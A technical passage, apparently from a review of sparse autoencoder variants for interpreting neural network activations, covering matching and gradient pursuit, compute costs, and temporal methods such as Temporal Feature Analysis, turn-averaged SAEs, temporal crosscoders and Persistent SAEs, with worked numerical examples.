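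MP-SAEs also let the experimenter change the number of steps after training. On DINOv2, additional steps steadily lowered the error. The error of a TopK SAE often rose when it used more atoms than in training, because its decoder had learned to work with a fixed number of atoms. The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on children's stories, where TopK and MP-SAEs both used 100 atoms per token in training. Early checkpoints of the MP-SAE gained little from extra steps, so the benefit depends on the learned atoms as well as the algorithm.

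CLIP represents pictures and captions as vectors in the same space. One-pass SAEs mostly learned separate atoms for pictures and captions, while the MP-SAE learned more atoms that responded to both. *From Flat to Hierarchical* suggests that the first steps remove what is specific to pictures or captions, leaving shared content for the later steps. This is plausible, but an atom that responds to both may not have the same meaning in each.

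### When pursuit finds the wrong atoms

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides a harder test, using synthetic activations with known features. The experiment gradually increased the overlap between the true features while every SAE used 25 atoms per vector. As the overlap increased, one-pass SAEs explained less of the variance and MP-SAEs explained more. However, the MP-SAEs' atoms matched the true features less well, and the MP-SAEs became less accurate at detecting when a feature was active. The paper concludes that the more flexible encoder uses chance overlaps between features to improve the reconstruction.

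For example, suppose the dictionary has three atoms in a plane, P = (1, 0), Q = (0.8, 0.6) and R = (0, 1), and the vector is 2P + Q = (2.8, 0.6).

| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Scores in the first round | 2.8 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Scores after subtracting 2.8P | 0 | 0.36 | 0.6 |
| Code after two steps | 2.8 | 0 | 0.6 |

Matching pursuit chooses P first and gives it all of the first channel, including the part that belongs to Q. Only the second channel remains, and R fits it better than Q does. The final code has two entries and no reconstruction error, but it uses R instead of Q. A TopK encoder with the same directions would keep the correct atoms, P and Q, but with weights of 2.8 and 2.6. Its reconstruction would be (4.88, 1.56), which is much too long. An experimenter who compared the two codes by reconstruction error would therefore choose the one from matching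 pursuit, even though it contains a wrong atom.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that greedy selection may work badly for features without a hierarchy. But the results on *SynthSAEBench* are not evidence against repeated steps in general. FISTA can reduce an entry that it made too large earlier. Choi and colleagues found that training with it made dictionaries more similar between runs. In the example above, the correct code has the smaller L1 norm (3 instead of 3.4), so an L1 method with a small penalty would favour it.

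### Gradient pursuit on a finished dictionary

Repeated steps can also be used only after training. The experimenter trains an ordinary SAE, discards its encoder and computes new codes for the same atoms. Gradient pursuit is one algorithm for this. Like matching pursuit, it adds the atom with the highest score, but it then adjusts the weights of all the atoms chosen so far. Let g hold the scores of these atoms and Dg be their sum weighted by those scores. The algorithm adds

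(‖g‖² / ‖Dg‖²) · g

to their weights, which is the best possible step in that direction. OMP would instead solve for the best weights exactly, which is harder to do efficiently for many vectors on a GPU. Gradient pursuit uses only matrix products and already has the scores it needs.

Interpretability researchers have tested this on language models by replacing a layer's activations with the reconstruction and measuring how much of the model's performance remained. At the same sparsity, gradient pursuit usually preserved more performance than the original encoder. It also did better than keeping the encoder's choice of atoms and refitting their weights, so it corrected errors other than shrinkage. In one comparison, the best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of about 100, even when the new codes were much sparser, so an SAE's L0 in training need not match the L0 used to interpret activations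 later.

The new codes may or may not be easier to interpret. The researchers examined one feature closely and found that the two methods largely agreed when it was strongly active but hardly at all when it was weakly active. They saw no obvious difference in clarity when they inspected a few features by hand, but they did not do a systematic blind comparison.

Gradient pursuit nearly always adds atoms that are almost at right angles to the ones already chosen. In the example with P, Q and R, once P has its best weight, only the part of Q at right angles to P can raise Q's score, so gradient pursuit would also choose R. If the network represents two related features by similar directions, this preference comes from the algorithm, not the network.

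The other concern is that the network itself may be unable to use some of the features that repeated steps find. A layer computes one set of inner products with its input and then applies a simple nonlinearity, which may not be enough to pick out a feature that becomes visible only after subtracting a dozen others. Bricken and colleagues preferred a simple encoder partly for this reason. The argument is not decisive, because later layers could in principle carry out further steps, but it does imply that an iterated code needs a further test, such as changing a feature and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

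### The cost of one code

The unit of computation here is one full scoring, in which the encoder takes the inner product of every atom with the signal at every position. The figures below are multiplication counts based on each design, not measured times. The winner-take-all example uses greyscale images, a three-layer encoder with 64 filters of 5 × 5 pixels in each layer, and 64 atoms of 11 × 11 pixels.

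| Encoder | Work for one code | Full scorings |
|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | One product with the encoder matrix | 1 |
| Winner-take-all | 206,400 multiplications per pixel | About 27 |
| CRsAE | 200 steps, or 54,000 multiplications per sample | 400 |
| MP-SAE | One scoring for each step | Number of steps |
| Gradient pursuit | One scoring and one small adjustment for each step | Slightly more than the number of steps |

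A single pass can therefore still require many multiplications. The winner-take-all encoder compares better on activation tensors, because the work of scoring the atoms grows with the number of channels, while only the encoder's first layer needs more computation. With 128 input channels, the same encoder would need about 410,000 multiplications per position, less than half the 991,000 for a full scoring.

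For a position-wise dictionary with 768 channels and 19,200 atoms, scoring every atom once takes 14.7 million multiplications per vector, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take 472 million. Storing the inner products between atoms, as Szlam and colleagues did, avoids most of these multiplications. After the first scoring, each step only updates the 19,200 scores, so 32 steps take about 4% more multiplications than one pass. The stored table would have 369 million entries, 25 times as many as the dictionary. It goes out of date whenever training changes the atoms, so it is most useful for a finished dictionary.

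Convolution makes it harder to split the work between processors. A position-wise pursuit can process all 784 positions of a 28 × 28 grid at once, because their codes do not affect one another. With atoms of 3 × 3 cells, each choice changes the scores at up to 25 starting positions, so nearby choices must be made one after another. The table also needs separate inner products for each of the 25 shifts. For 8,192 atoms, that is about 1.7 billion numbers, or half as many if the table uses the symmetry between opposite shifts.

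## Language models: what coding each token alone misses

Coding each token position separately records the same information many times. In a 500-token English passage, an atom for "English" needs 500 code entries, one per token. A position-wise SAE also cannot use the constraints between neighbouring tokens. For example, one activation vector may indicate the middle of a long English passage and another the middle of a long Chinese passage, but the two never occur side by side in ordinary text.

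### Spurious localisation

The repeated cost can make an atom's activity misleading. Suppose a property of the whole passage adds a direction of unit length to every activation vector, with a strength s that varies a little from token to token. As in the earlier example of shrinkage, an L1 penalty lowers the weight from s to s − λ/2, or to zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 1, six tokens might look like this:

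| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the property | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Weight in the code | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

The property holds at all six tokens, but the atom is active at only three. This is spurious localisation, in which a property of a region of text appears in the code as a series of local events. TopK can have the same effect, because when a token has many properties of its own, the atoms for those properties can outscore the atom for the passage and leave it out of the top k.

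Someone labelling the atom would probably name the obvious topic shared by the texts that activate it most, and miss the irregular pattern within each text.

The penalty may also favour atoms for local properties from the start, since an atom that stays active through a whole passage adds to the penalty at every token. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) say in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs often find shallow features, such as an atom in a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B that responds to "The" at the start of sentences. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) report in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* that atoms for broader concepts commonly activate at scattered positions.

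Scattered activity may also occur because the model stores information about a passage at only a few tokens. Der and colleagues cite earlier findings that a full stop can hold a summary of its sentence, and that the last token of a long name holds much of the model's information about the person or thing named. An atom active only at such tokens would be localised correctly. The atom's scores before thresholding could help separate the two cases. At tokens where the atom is inactive, the scores should be just below the threshold if the localisation is spurious and near zero if it is real.

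### Whether one position is the right unit

The usual defence of position-wise coding is that the network also processes positions separately. Each linear map in a layer takes the vector at one position, so it cannot directly use a feature that is undetectable in any single vector.

But attention combines vectors from many positions. Before the last attention layer, the same vector can mean different things in two passages, because later layers can still use the other tokens to resolve the ambiguity. Taken literally, the defence would describe a model that predicts each word from the current word alone. The objection is weaker near the output, where few or no attention layers remain.

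An autoencoder could also use attention, with an encoder that looks back at earlier tokens and records only what has changed. "This text is in English" would need one entry, at the first token where the language became clear, and the decoder would carry it forward. If the text switched to Cantonese, new entries would turn English off and Cantonese on. The 500-token passage would need one entry for its language, compared with about 100 for a convolutional atom covering five tokens.

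Such an autoencoder could be too powerful. It could chain calculations from token to token, and its codes might then depend on a computation as hard to understand as the one they were supposed to explain.

### The assumption behind the SAE objective

*Priors in Time* makes the complaint about ignored neighbours precise by reading the SAE objective as maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation, which means choosing the codes that are most probable given the activations. By Bayes' rule,

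P(codes | activations) ∝ P(activations | codes) × P(codes).

The second factor is the prior, which describes the codes one expects before seeing any activations. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum:

−log P(activations | codes) − log P(codes).

If each channel has Gaussian noise with variance ½, the first term is the squared error Σ‖xₜ − Dzₜ‖², apart from a constant. The SAE adds λΣS(zₜ) to that error, so this penalty has to be the second term. Undoing the logarithm gives

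P(z₁, …, z_T) ∝ exp(−λS(z₁)) × exp(−λS(z₂)) × … × exp(−λS(z_T)).

The joint probability is a product of one factor per token, and every factor has the same form. The objective therefore assumes that the code at each token is drawn independently from a single distribution, so the number of active atoms has the same distribution at the first token as at the five-hundredth. BatchTopK lets the number differ between individual tokens but still assumes the same expected number at every position.

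Assuming that an atom's activations are independent across tokens can greatly underestimate the probability of a long run. Suppose an atom for a topic is active at one token in a hundred, and that once it is active it has a 99% chance of being active at the next token. The true probability that it is active at ten given tokens in a row is 0.01 × 0.99⁹, or about 0.009. Under independence it is 0.01¹⁰. The objective uses the negative logarithm of the probability, so it penalizes the run by 46 instead of 4.7.

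However, a prior only favours some codes over others. An encoder can still give neighbouring tokens similar codes if their activations are similar, just as position-wise atoms for images could follow the outline of an object. The prior matters most when the evidence at a single token is weak, as in the example of spurious localisation, where the neighbouring tokens could have provided enough evidence.

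### What the activations look like

*Priors in Time* tests the assumption against activations from Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The clearest conflict is that a token's context can account for much of its activation vector. The paper projects the vector at one token onto the space spanned by the vectors before it. With 500 preceding tokens, this explains up to 80% of the variance. By chance, 500 random directions among Gemma's 2,304 channels would capture only about 22% of a vector with no preferred direction.

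The relationship between tokens also changes over a passage. The experiment measured the cosine similarity between each token's vector and the vectors 5 to 20 tokens earlier, and the similarity at a given distance varied with the token's position.

The evidence against a constant number of active concepts is less direct. It relies on the effective dimension of the activations at a given position, collected from many texts:

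effective dimension = 1 / (average squared cosine similarity between two texts).

The measure equals k when the vectors spread evenly over k perpendicular directions. It rose steadily with position in the text, but stayed nearly constant when the researchers shuffled the positions within each text. *Priors in Time* concludes that later tokens need more concepts. But the measure would also rise if every token had exactly one active concept and later tokens drew theirs from a wider range. The rise therefore shows that activations vary more across texts at later positions, not necessarily that each one contains more active concepts.

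If activations do become denser, a small L0 causes a further problem. A fixed set of K atoms can span at most K dimensions, so where activations vary smoothly in more than K dimensions, an accurate SAE has to switch atoms between neighbouring points. For example, with one active atom per vector, each atom can only reconstruct points on a line, so an SAE has to divide a smooth plane of activations among many atoms. Two nearly identical activations can then have entirely different codes.

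Three recent methods try to use context while keeping each atom one token long. Temporal crosscoders and Persistent SAEs instead model several tokens together.

### Splitting each activation into old and new

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that *Priors in Time* proposes, comes closest to an autoencoder that records only changes. It splits each activation vector into a part that the context can supply and a part that is new:

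xₜ ≈ Dpₜ + Dnₜ.

The predictive code p and the novel code n share a dictionary. The encoder computes them as follows:

1. Score every atom at the current token and at all earlier tokens, and apply a ReLU.
2. Use an attention layer to compare the current scores with the earlier ones, and combine the earlier ones into the predictive code, giving more weight to the better matches.
3. Subtract Dpₜ from the activation vector.
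4. Encode what remains with an ordinary TopK or BatchTopK step, which gives the novel code.

Only the novel code has to be sparse, so the assumption of independence applies to what each token adds, and the full codes may be correlated. Even this weaker assumption may be wrong, as *Priors in Time* acknowledges, because new information can also be correlated from token to token. The current activation helps choose the weights in step 2, so the method is not "predictive" in the sense of forecasting a vector it hasn't seen.

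The researchers trained it on a billion activation vectors from the middle of Gemma 2 2B, along with ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. It reconstructed the activations about as well as the best of these. Its FVE on stories was 0.73, compared with 0.72 for BatchTopK, and they tied on web text (0.79) and computer code (0.75). A version with only the predictive part had an FVE between 0.29 and 0.40. This is some evidence that the attention layer isn't powerful enough to reconstruct the activations on its own in ways nobody can inspect.

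In the full model, the predictive part accounts for about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but on its own it explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. This is possible because a large component that hardly changes adds much to a vector's length but little to its variance. The novel part explains about 65% of the variance.

The predictive and novel codes separate slow changes from fast ones. The researchers divided the activations of each story into slowly and quickly varying components, and compared each component with the codes using a similarity score that is 1 for matching geometry. The predictive code scored 0.75 with the slow component and 0.18 with the fast one. The novel code scored almost the reverse. The SAEs scored about 0.36 and 0.54, so they captured some of the slow component but mixed it with the rest. On 50 synthetic stories with marked changes of scene,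 predictive codes were much more similar within a scene than across scenes, whereas the SAE codes were mostly dissimilar both within and across scenes.

Another test used garden-path sentences, such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. Clusters of SAE codes followed the misleading reading, while the predictive codes grouped the words according to the correct one. The similarities between the predictive codes of the subject, verb and object were also nearly the same in ambiguous sentences as in unambiguous versions such as "The sailors man the boat". *Priors in Time* takes both results as a sign that the code reflects the correct grammar. The similarity result is weak evidence for this, because a code that changes slowly would be fairly insensitive to replacing one word whether or not it represented grammar.

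In the strongest test, the researchers placed nine words on a 3 × 3 grid, walked at random between neighbouring words, and gave the model the resulting list. With enough context, the model's predictions follow the grid, which it can only have learned from the list. A two-dimensional projection of the predictive codes showed the grid clearly, while the SAE codes showed it only partly. The researchers then tried to move the model to another place on the grid by replacing the last token's representation. This changed the next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words with predictive codes, but did not work with SAE codes. The result is far from full control, but it shows that the predictive code contains something the model uses.

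The main loss is sparsity. The predictive code uses around 2,000 of roughly 10,000 atoms, too many for anyone to read as a list of concepts. It is still simple in another sense, because its effective rank over a passage is only 20 to 30, similar to the low-rank code maps described earlier. *Priors in Time* interprets the predictive code through similarity maps and projections, and uses the standard method of labelling single atoms only for the novel code.

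A weighted combination of earlier tokens also does not record their order, except where the activations already contain that information.

Training can also fail because the two parts compete to explain the same activations. In Llama, the novel part sometimes took over suddenly and left the predictive part useless. Changing from TopK to BatchTopK solved this in the middle layers, but at layer 26, about four fifths of the way through the network, the novel part still came to dominate. Position-wise coding may therefore suit late layers better than middle ones, which would fit the point that layers near the output need less information from other tokens.

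### Rewarding neighbours for similar codes

Bhalla and colleagues' Temporal SAE keeps the ordinary encoder and changes only the training loss. It reserves 20% of the atoms for "high-level" properties, such as the subject of a text, and leaves the other 80% for details such as parts of speech. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the high-level atoms must also reconstruct the activation on their own.

A contrastive loss then rewards the high-level codes for being similar at adjacent tokens and different across texts. Each training batch contains pairs of adjacent tokens from many texts. If hₜ is the high-level code of a token and s is cosine similarity, the loss for that token is

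−log [exp s(hₜ, hₜ₋₁) / Σⱼ exp s(hₜ, hⱼ)],

where j runs over the earlier token of every pair in the batch. A second term does the same with the roles reversed. For example, suppose there are two pairs, and a token's similarity is 0.9 with its own neighbour and 0.1 with the other text. The loss is 0.37. If the high-level code were the same everywhere, both similarities would be 1 and the loss would rise to 0.69. The comparison with other texts therefore prevents the atoms from achieving perfect smoothness by never changing. Researchers have used related losses for video.

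Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,000 atoms and an average of 20 active per token on Pythia-160m and Gemma 2 2B. Their smoothness score takes each atom's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activations, so lower numbers mean smoother codes. These are the results for Gemma:

| SAE | FVE | Smoothness, all atoms | High-level atoms | Other atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
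| Temporal | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.13 | – | – |

The temporal loss barely worsens reconstruction, but it makes the code only slightly smoother over the whole dictionary. It mainly sorts slow atoms into one group and fast atoms into the other. The results on Pythia follow the same pattern.

To find out what the codes contain, Bhalla and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes for exam questions from many subjects. The Temporal SAE's codes were better for identifying the subject and the particular question a token came from, and about as good for identifying its part of speech. The improvement for the particular question is less surprising, because the contrastive loss directly trains the codes to distinguish one text from another. The improvement for the subject is stronger evidence, because the loss contains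 no information about which questions share a subject.

The experimenter's settings partly determine the trade-off between how much the dictionary captures about passages and how much about words. Comparing each token with a random one from the previous 25, instead of its immediate neighbour, raised accuracy for the particular question by 0.11 and lowered it for parts of speech by 0.10. Reserving half the atoms for high-level properties had a similar effect. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the contrastive loss with a simple penalty on differences between neighbours, accuracy for the subject fell by 0.07.

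They also joined four unrelated texts, including a letter by Charles Darwin and an article about *Animal Farm*, and plotted the eight most active atoms. Most switched on and off near the joins, but some stayed active into the next text. The encoder processes one token at a time and cannot carry information from one to the next, so the model's activations must still have contained traces of the earlier text.

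High-level atoms may be more useful for steering, which means adding an atom's direction to the activations to influence what the model writes. In a test of 30 features, scored mainly by another language model, the Temporal SAE gave a better balance between mentioning the intended subject and keeping the text coherent. Strong steering with ordinary SAEs often made the model repeat a single word.

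The training loss encourages smoothness, so a smooth code does not prove that the model represents passages smoothly. The results do show that a smooth code fits the activations nearly as well as an unrestricted one. The method also does not help with ordered patterns. If the first token of a name has one direction and the second token has another, the contrastive loss discourages the high-level atoms from representing that change. The other atoms can represent it, but only as two separate events.

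### One code for a whole turn

Der and colleagues give up on individual tokens. In a conversation, they average the activation vectors over one turn, meaning a single message from the user or the model, and train an SAE on the average x̄:

loss = ‖x̄ − x̂‖².

Nothing else about the SAE changes. The experiment used Qwen-2.5-7B, a dictionary of 32,768 atoms, and a million real conversations. With 128 active atoms per vector, a per-token SAE produces about 21,500 nonzero code entries for an average turn of about 168 tokens, while the turn-averaged SAE produces 128.

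Averaging preserves directions that persist across tokens and shrinks those that appear briefly. A direction with strength 1 at all 168 tokens keeps that strength in the average, while a direction with strength 10 at only one token shrinks to 0.06. This removes much of the detail about particular words, but it would also hide a brief, important event, such as one dangerous instruction in a long answer. Word order can still affect the average, because the model computes different activations for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", but the code cannot show where in the turn anything happened.

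Der and colleagues also tried two combined designs. The decoupled design uses one SAE for the average and another for each token's difference from it. The nested design uses a single SAE in which half the atoms must reconstruct the average and all of them must reconstruct each token. This table gives the squared error divided by the average squared length of the vectors, so a reconstruction of all zeros would score 1.

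| SAE | Error on turn averages | Error on single tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 0.097 | 1.799 |
| Per-token | 0.355 | 0.162 |
| Nested | 0.116 | 0.167 |
| Decoupled | 0.128 | 0.212 |

On single tokens, the turn-averaged SAE is worse than no reconstruction. The nested SAE is nearly as good as each specialist at its own task.

In one example, the model was asked for the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 and answered 95. The per-token SAE's most active features concerned digits and arithmetic, while the turn-averaged SAE's included one for incorrect answers to puzzles of this kind. Der and colleagues chose such examples by hand for the contrast between the two SAEs, so they also ran larger tests on 2,000 turns.

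In one test, a language model was given descriptions of a turn's features and had to pick out the turn from ten candidates. It succeeded 95% of the time with per-token features, ranked by their highest activation, and 74% of the time with turn-averaged features. In another test, it was given a summary of the turn and had to choose which of two feature lists described the turn more completely. It chose the turn-averaged list in 79.7% of direct comparisons. The same three researchers report 77% in a shorter account in *Circuits Updates*, a collection of early results that Anthropic published in June 2026, and ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

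The design of the second test favours the turn-averaged features. The summaries had 24 fields for properties such as tone, topic and intent, and were not supposed to quote the text, so details of wording counted for little. The judge was also unreliable. It preferred turn-averaged features in 49% of all comparisons, no better than chance, when Der and colleagues supplied the beginning of its answer, and in 63% to 83% under three other set-ups. The turn-averaged SAE also came first when descriptions and summaries were compared by numerical similarity, without a judge, but it scored only 0.663 against 0.647 for the better per-token list.

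The saving is most useful for attribution graphs, which trace how features in earlier layers affect later ones and the output. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, a graph over four layers has about 5,000 possible nodes with turn-averaged features and 128,000 with per-token features. Der and colleagues tested the graphs on 300 conversations by adding a feature's direction to the activations and measuring the effect on later features. The predicted effects correlated with the measured ones for every type of SAE, but least well for the turn-averaged SAE, which also scored lowest on how much of the model's computation its features accounted for. The nested SAE scored highest on that measure, even though it reconstructed single tokens slightly less accurately than the per-token SAE.

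## Language models: atoms that span several tokens

Most of the methods in the previous section reconstruct activations one token at a time. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) points out that this includes the Temporal SAE, which aligns the codes of neighbouring tokens but still reconstructs each token from its own code. One variant in that paper instead predicts the average activation of a neighbouring passage.

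Two recent methods come closer to a convolutional dictionary because their atoms span several tokens. Temporal crosscoders give each atom a separate direction for every token in a short window. Persistent SAEs give each atom a single direction that fades over the following tokens.

### One code for several layers

Crosscoders were first a tool for studying layers. A feature that one layer computes often stays in the residual stream for many more layers, so SAEs trained on each layer find it again and again. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed a single code for all the layers. If xₗ is a token's activation vector at layer l, the crosscoder computes

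z = ReLU(Σₗ Wₗxₗ + c)

x̂ₗ = Dₗz + bₗ.

Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, but all layers share the code z. Atom j consists of column j from each decoder matrix, so it has one vector per layer, and a single code entry activates all of them. *fmxcoders* (2026) writes the model with a general sparsification step instead of the ReLU, so TopK could also be used.

The sparsity penalty affects whether one long atom has an advantage over several short ones. The convolutional penalty uses the length of the whole atom, so the earlier atom A with weight 3 had a penalty of about 4.2, compared with 6 for two short atoms. Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder instead multiplies each code entry by the sum of the lengths of the atom's vectors. If A's two vectors belonged to two layers, its penalty would be 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, so the long atom would have no advantage. Lindsey and colleagues preferred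 the sum partly because it makes the loss comparable with that of separate SAEs, but they report that using the length of the whole atom gives a better trade-off between error and the number of active atoms across all layers.

A preliminary experiment on an 18-layer model compared a single crosscoder for all the layers with 18 separate SAEs. With the same total number of atoms, the crosscoder had a much lower loss. But training a crosscoder takes as much computation as training 18 SAEs that each have as many atoms as the crosscoder. When a lot of computation was used, the crosscoder needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. Its clearest advantage was that it needed far fewer active atoms to describe the whole model with the same error.

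The atoms' directions were more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they often changed substantially, even where the atom remained strong. A rank-one atom, which has one direction for all layers, could not have represented these changes.

### From layers to tokens

A crosscoder can read from different models or different positions in a text, as well as from different layers, according to *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025). *Crosscoding Through Time*, which the International Conference on Machine Learning listed in 2026, covers crosscoders that read from different positions and calls them temporal crosscoders. Its abstract gives results but not the architecture, so the construction here is inferred from the general definition of a crosscoder.

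For a window of k tokens starting at token t, the natural version is

z(t) = σ(Σₛ Wₛx(t + s) + c)

x̂(t + s) = Dₛz(t) + bₛ,

with s running from 0 to k − 1. The matrices depend on the place within the window but not on t, so an atom can occur anywhere in the text. Column j of D₀ to Dₖ₋₁ gives k vectors with no restriction on how they differ, which is exactly a full convolutional atom. The encoder can use any of the tokens in the window, but it makes only one pass.

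The results on layers do not necessarily apply to tokens. Separate SAEs for 18 layers have 18 dictionaries, so a feature that persists across layers takes up an atom in each. The crosscoder saves dictionary space by merging these atoms. An ordinary SAE already uses the same dictionary at every token, so it has no duplicates of this kind to merge. Any saving would have to come from the code, where one entry might replace several at neighbouring tokens.

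A temporal crosscoder also needs more parameters and computation than an SAE. For Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 16,384 atoms has about 75 million parameters. A crosscoder with the same number of atoms and a window of five tokens would have about 377 million, and computing each code would take about five times as many multiplications.

### Separate windows or overlapping sums

If the window moves forward one token at a time, each token belongs to several windows. The crosscoder can rebuild each window on its own, or it can add up the contributions from all the windows that cover a token. Leaving out the offsets, the two squared errors are

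separate windows: Σₜ Σₛ ‖x(t + s) − Dₛz(t)‖²

convolution: Σₚ ‖x(p) − Σₛ Dₛz(p − s)‖².

With separate windows, each code has to account for everything in its window. In a convolutional dictionary, the codes share the work.

The example with atoms A and B shows the difference. B is (1, 0) followed by (1, 0). A occurs at position 2 with weight 3 and B at position 3 with weight 1, which gives a signal of (0, 0), (3, 0), (1, 3), (1, 0), (0, 0). The convolutional code has two entries. Separate windows of two positions need these codes:

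| Window | Activations | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | (0, 0), (3, 0) | 3 × beginning |
| 2–3 | (3, 0), (1, 3) | 3 × A, 1 × beginning |
| 3–4 | (1, 3), (1, 0) | 3 × end of A, 1 × B |
| 4–5 | (1, 0), (0, 0) | 1 × end of B |

The code now has six entries. The dictionary needs three more atoms for patterns that a window cuts off: one for the beginning that A and B share, and one for each of their ends. A longer window can cut a pattern in more places, so the dictionary needs more of these fragments.

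Non-overlapping windows would reduce the number of entries to three, but the code would depend on where the windows begin. For example, A stays whole if the windows are 2–3 and 4–5 but is split if they are 1–2 and 3–4. Averaging the overlapping reconstructions after training would not help either, because training would already have required each code to reconstruct its window by itself.

The usual crosscoder loss, applied to windows of text, would reconstruct each window separately. The abstract of *Crosscoding Through Time* does not say whether temporal crosscoders do this or add overlapping atoms together. If they reconstruct windows separately, their atoms are like those of a convolutional dictionary, but their code is not convolutional, and some atoms may be only fragments of patterns.

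Lindsey and colleagues also tested crosscoders that they called "convolutional", which had the opposite limitation. They assigned each atom to a fixed group of neighbouring layers, so no atom could occur at a different depth, although overlapping atoms did add up. They hoped that an intermediate window would give most of the benefit of spanning every layer with much less computation. Instead, the loss changed roughly linearly as the window grew from one layer to all 18, and a crosscoder with limited windows did about as well as a smaller unrestricted one that used the same amount of computation. There may still be a best window length for tokens, because dependence may fall off differently between tokens than between layers.

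### TempBench and backtracking

*Crosscoding Through Time* also introduces TempBench, a set of synthetic and real tasks for testing how well dictionaries capture structure over time. Temporal crosscoders outperformed ordinary SAEs and other temporal methods in both synthetic settings and in two of the four real ones. They came first more often than any other method tested. The mixed results on real tasks suggest that longer atoms help with some properties of text but not all.

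Reasoning models sometimes backtrack, abandoning one line of thought and trying another. Temporal crosscoders detected backtracking at a 40% higher rate than ordinary SAEs and were 15% more effective at inducing it.

The practical size of the first improvement depends on the SAE's detection rate, which the abstract doesn't give. A 40% relative increase would raise a detection rate of 50% to 70%, but would raise a rate of 10% to only 14%.

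Backtracking is a sensible test of multi-token atoms because evidence of it may build up over several tokens. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* studies backtracking through the word "wait", which reasoning models often write when they start to reconsider. The study trained a crosscoder on a reasoning model and its base model, selected the features that strongly influenced "wait", and tested how steering with them changed the model's reasoning. The crosscoder read one token at a time, so its features spanned the two models but not several tokens.

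A temporal crosscoder's code draws on five tokens, so it has more evidence than an SAE's code for one token and could give better detection even if token order doesn't matter. A fair control would give the classifier the SAE's codes for the same five tokens, or their average. Another useful test would be to retrain the crosscoder after shuffling the tokens' activation vectors within each window. Its performance should fall if it used order, but change little if it mainly pooled evidence.

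The result on inducing backtracking is harder to explain by the amount of evidence alone, because steering uses the atom's directions. A temporal crosscoder has several directions per atom, though, so its advantage could come from changing several tokens instead of one. The comparison with SAEs would need to use the same total size of change for both methods.

### Atoms that fade

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses a more restrictive design. Its encoder reads one token, as in an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but each activation also contributes to the tokens that follow. Lindsey and colleagues had tried a similar design across layers, with atoms that each read one layer and wrote to that layer and all later ones. Those crosscoders needed dictionaries three to four times as large to match the loss of an unrestricted crosscoder, but they were more convenient for tracing causes through the network.

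Let aⱼ(t) be the activation of atom j at token t. The Persistent SAE keeps a state hⱼ for each atom and updates it by

hⱼ(t) = λⱼhⱼ(t − 1) + (1 − λⱼ)aⱼ(t).

The state starts at zero. Here λⱼ is a persistence coefficient between 0 and 0.999, which training learns separately for each atom, and not the weight of a sparsity penalty. The decoder then uses the state as its code:

x̂(t) = Σⱼ hⱼ(t)dⱼ + b,

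where dⱼ is the atom's direction.

The formula for the state refers to the previous state, which refers to the one before it. Substituting them one after another gives

hⱼ(t) = (1 − λⱼ)[aⱼ(t) + λⱼaⱼ(t − 1) + λⱼ²aⱼ(t − 2) + …],

and the reconstruction becomes

x̂(t) = b + Σⱼ Σₛ aⱼ(t − s) · (1 − λⱼ)λⱼˢ dⱼ.

This is the convolutional model with a as the code. The atom's vector at offset s is its single direction dⱼ multiplied by (1 − λⱼ)λⱼˢ, so the atom has rank one and its profile decays exponentially. Contributions from different tokens add up, with no separate windows. The atom has no fixed length, although the training sequences limited its reach to 256 tokens.

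For example, if λ = 0.9, an activation of 10 contributes 1 at its own token, 0.9 at the next, then 0.81, and so on. The contribution halves about every 6.6 tokens (ln 0.5 / ln 0.9 ≈ 6.6). If the text continued indefinitely, the contributions would add up to 10. If λ = 0, all 10 go to the current token, and the method is an ordinary SAE.

The decaying shape is not well suited to steady signals. Suppose a topic adds strength 5 to every token of a passage, and the encoder outputs an activation of 5 each time. With λ = 0.9, the state rises gradually towards 5, from 0.5 at the first token to 2.6 at the seventh. The first activation would have to be 50 for the state to start at 5. The encoder receives only the current vector, so it can output 50 only if that vector indicates that the passage has just begun. Holding the state at 5 then requires a new activation of 5 at every later token. The shape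 therefore reduces the number of nonzero entries only where the signal itself fades or where a varying strength is good enough.

A similar problem occurs at the end of a passage. Activations cannot be negative, so the encoder cannot switch the topic off, and a third of the last activation's strength remains ten tokens later.

### Testing persistence with shuffled documents

Before training the new model, the researchers checked whether the features of ordinary SAEs persist. They used the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. For each feature, they measured how strongly later activation vectors pointed along its direction, using

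persistence = (later projection − average projection) / (projection when active − average projection).

If a feature's projection is usually 1, rises to 5 when the feature is active, and falls to 2 after another 16 tokens, its persistence at 16 tokens is (2 − 1)/(5 − 1) = 0.25.

A feature might persist merely because words in the same sentence are related. As a control, the researchers joined sentences from different documents. This kept each sentence intact but removed the document's shared subject. Persistence fell much faster in the shuffled text. They fitted a power law to the decline, with an exponent of about 0.32 for real documents and about 0.9 for shuffled ones. By these curves, persistence at 64 tokens would be 26% of its value at one token in real documents and about 2% in shuffled ones.

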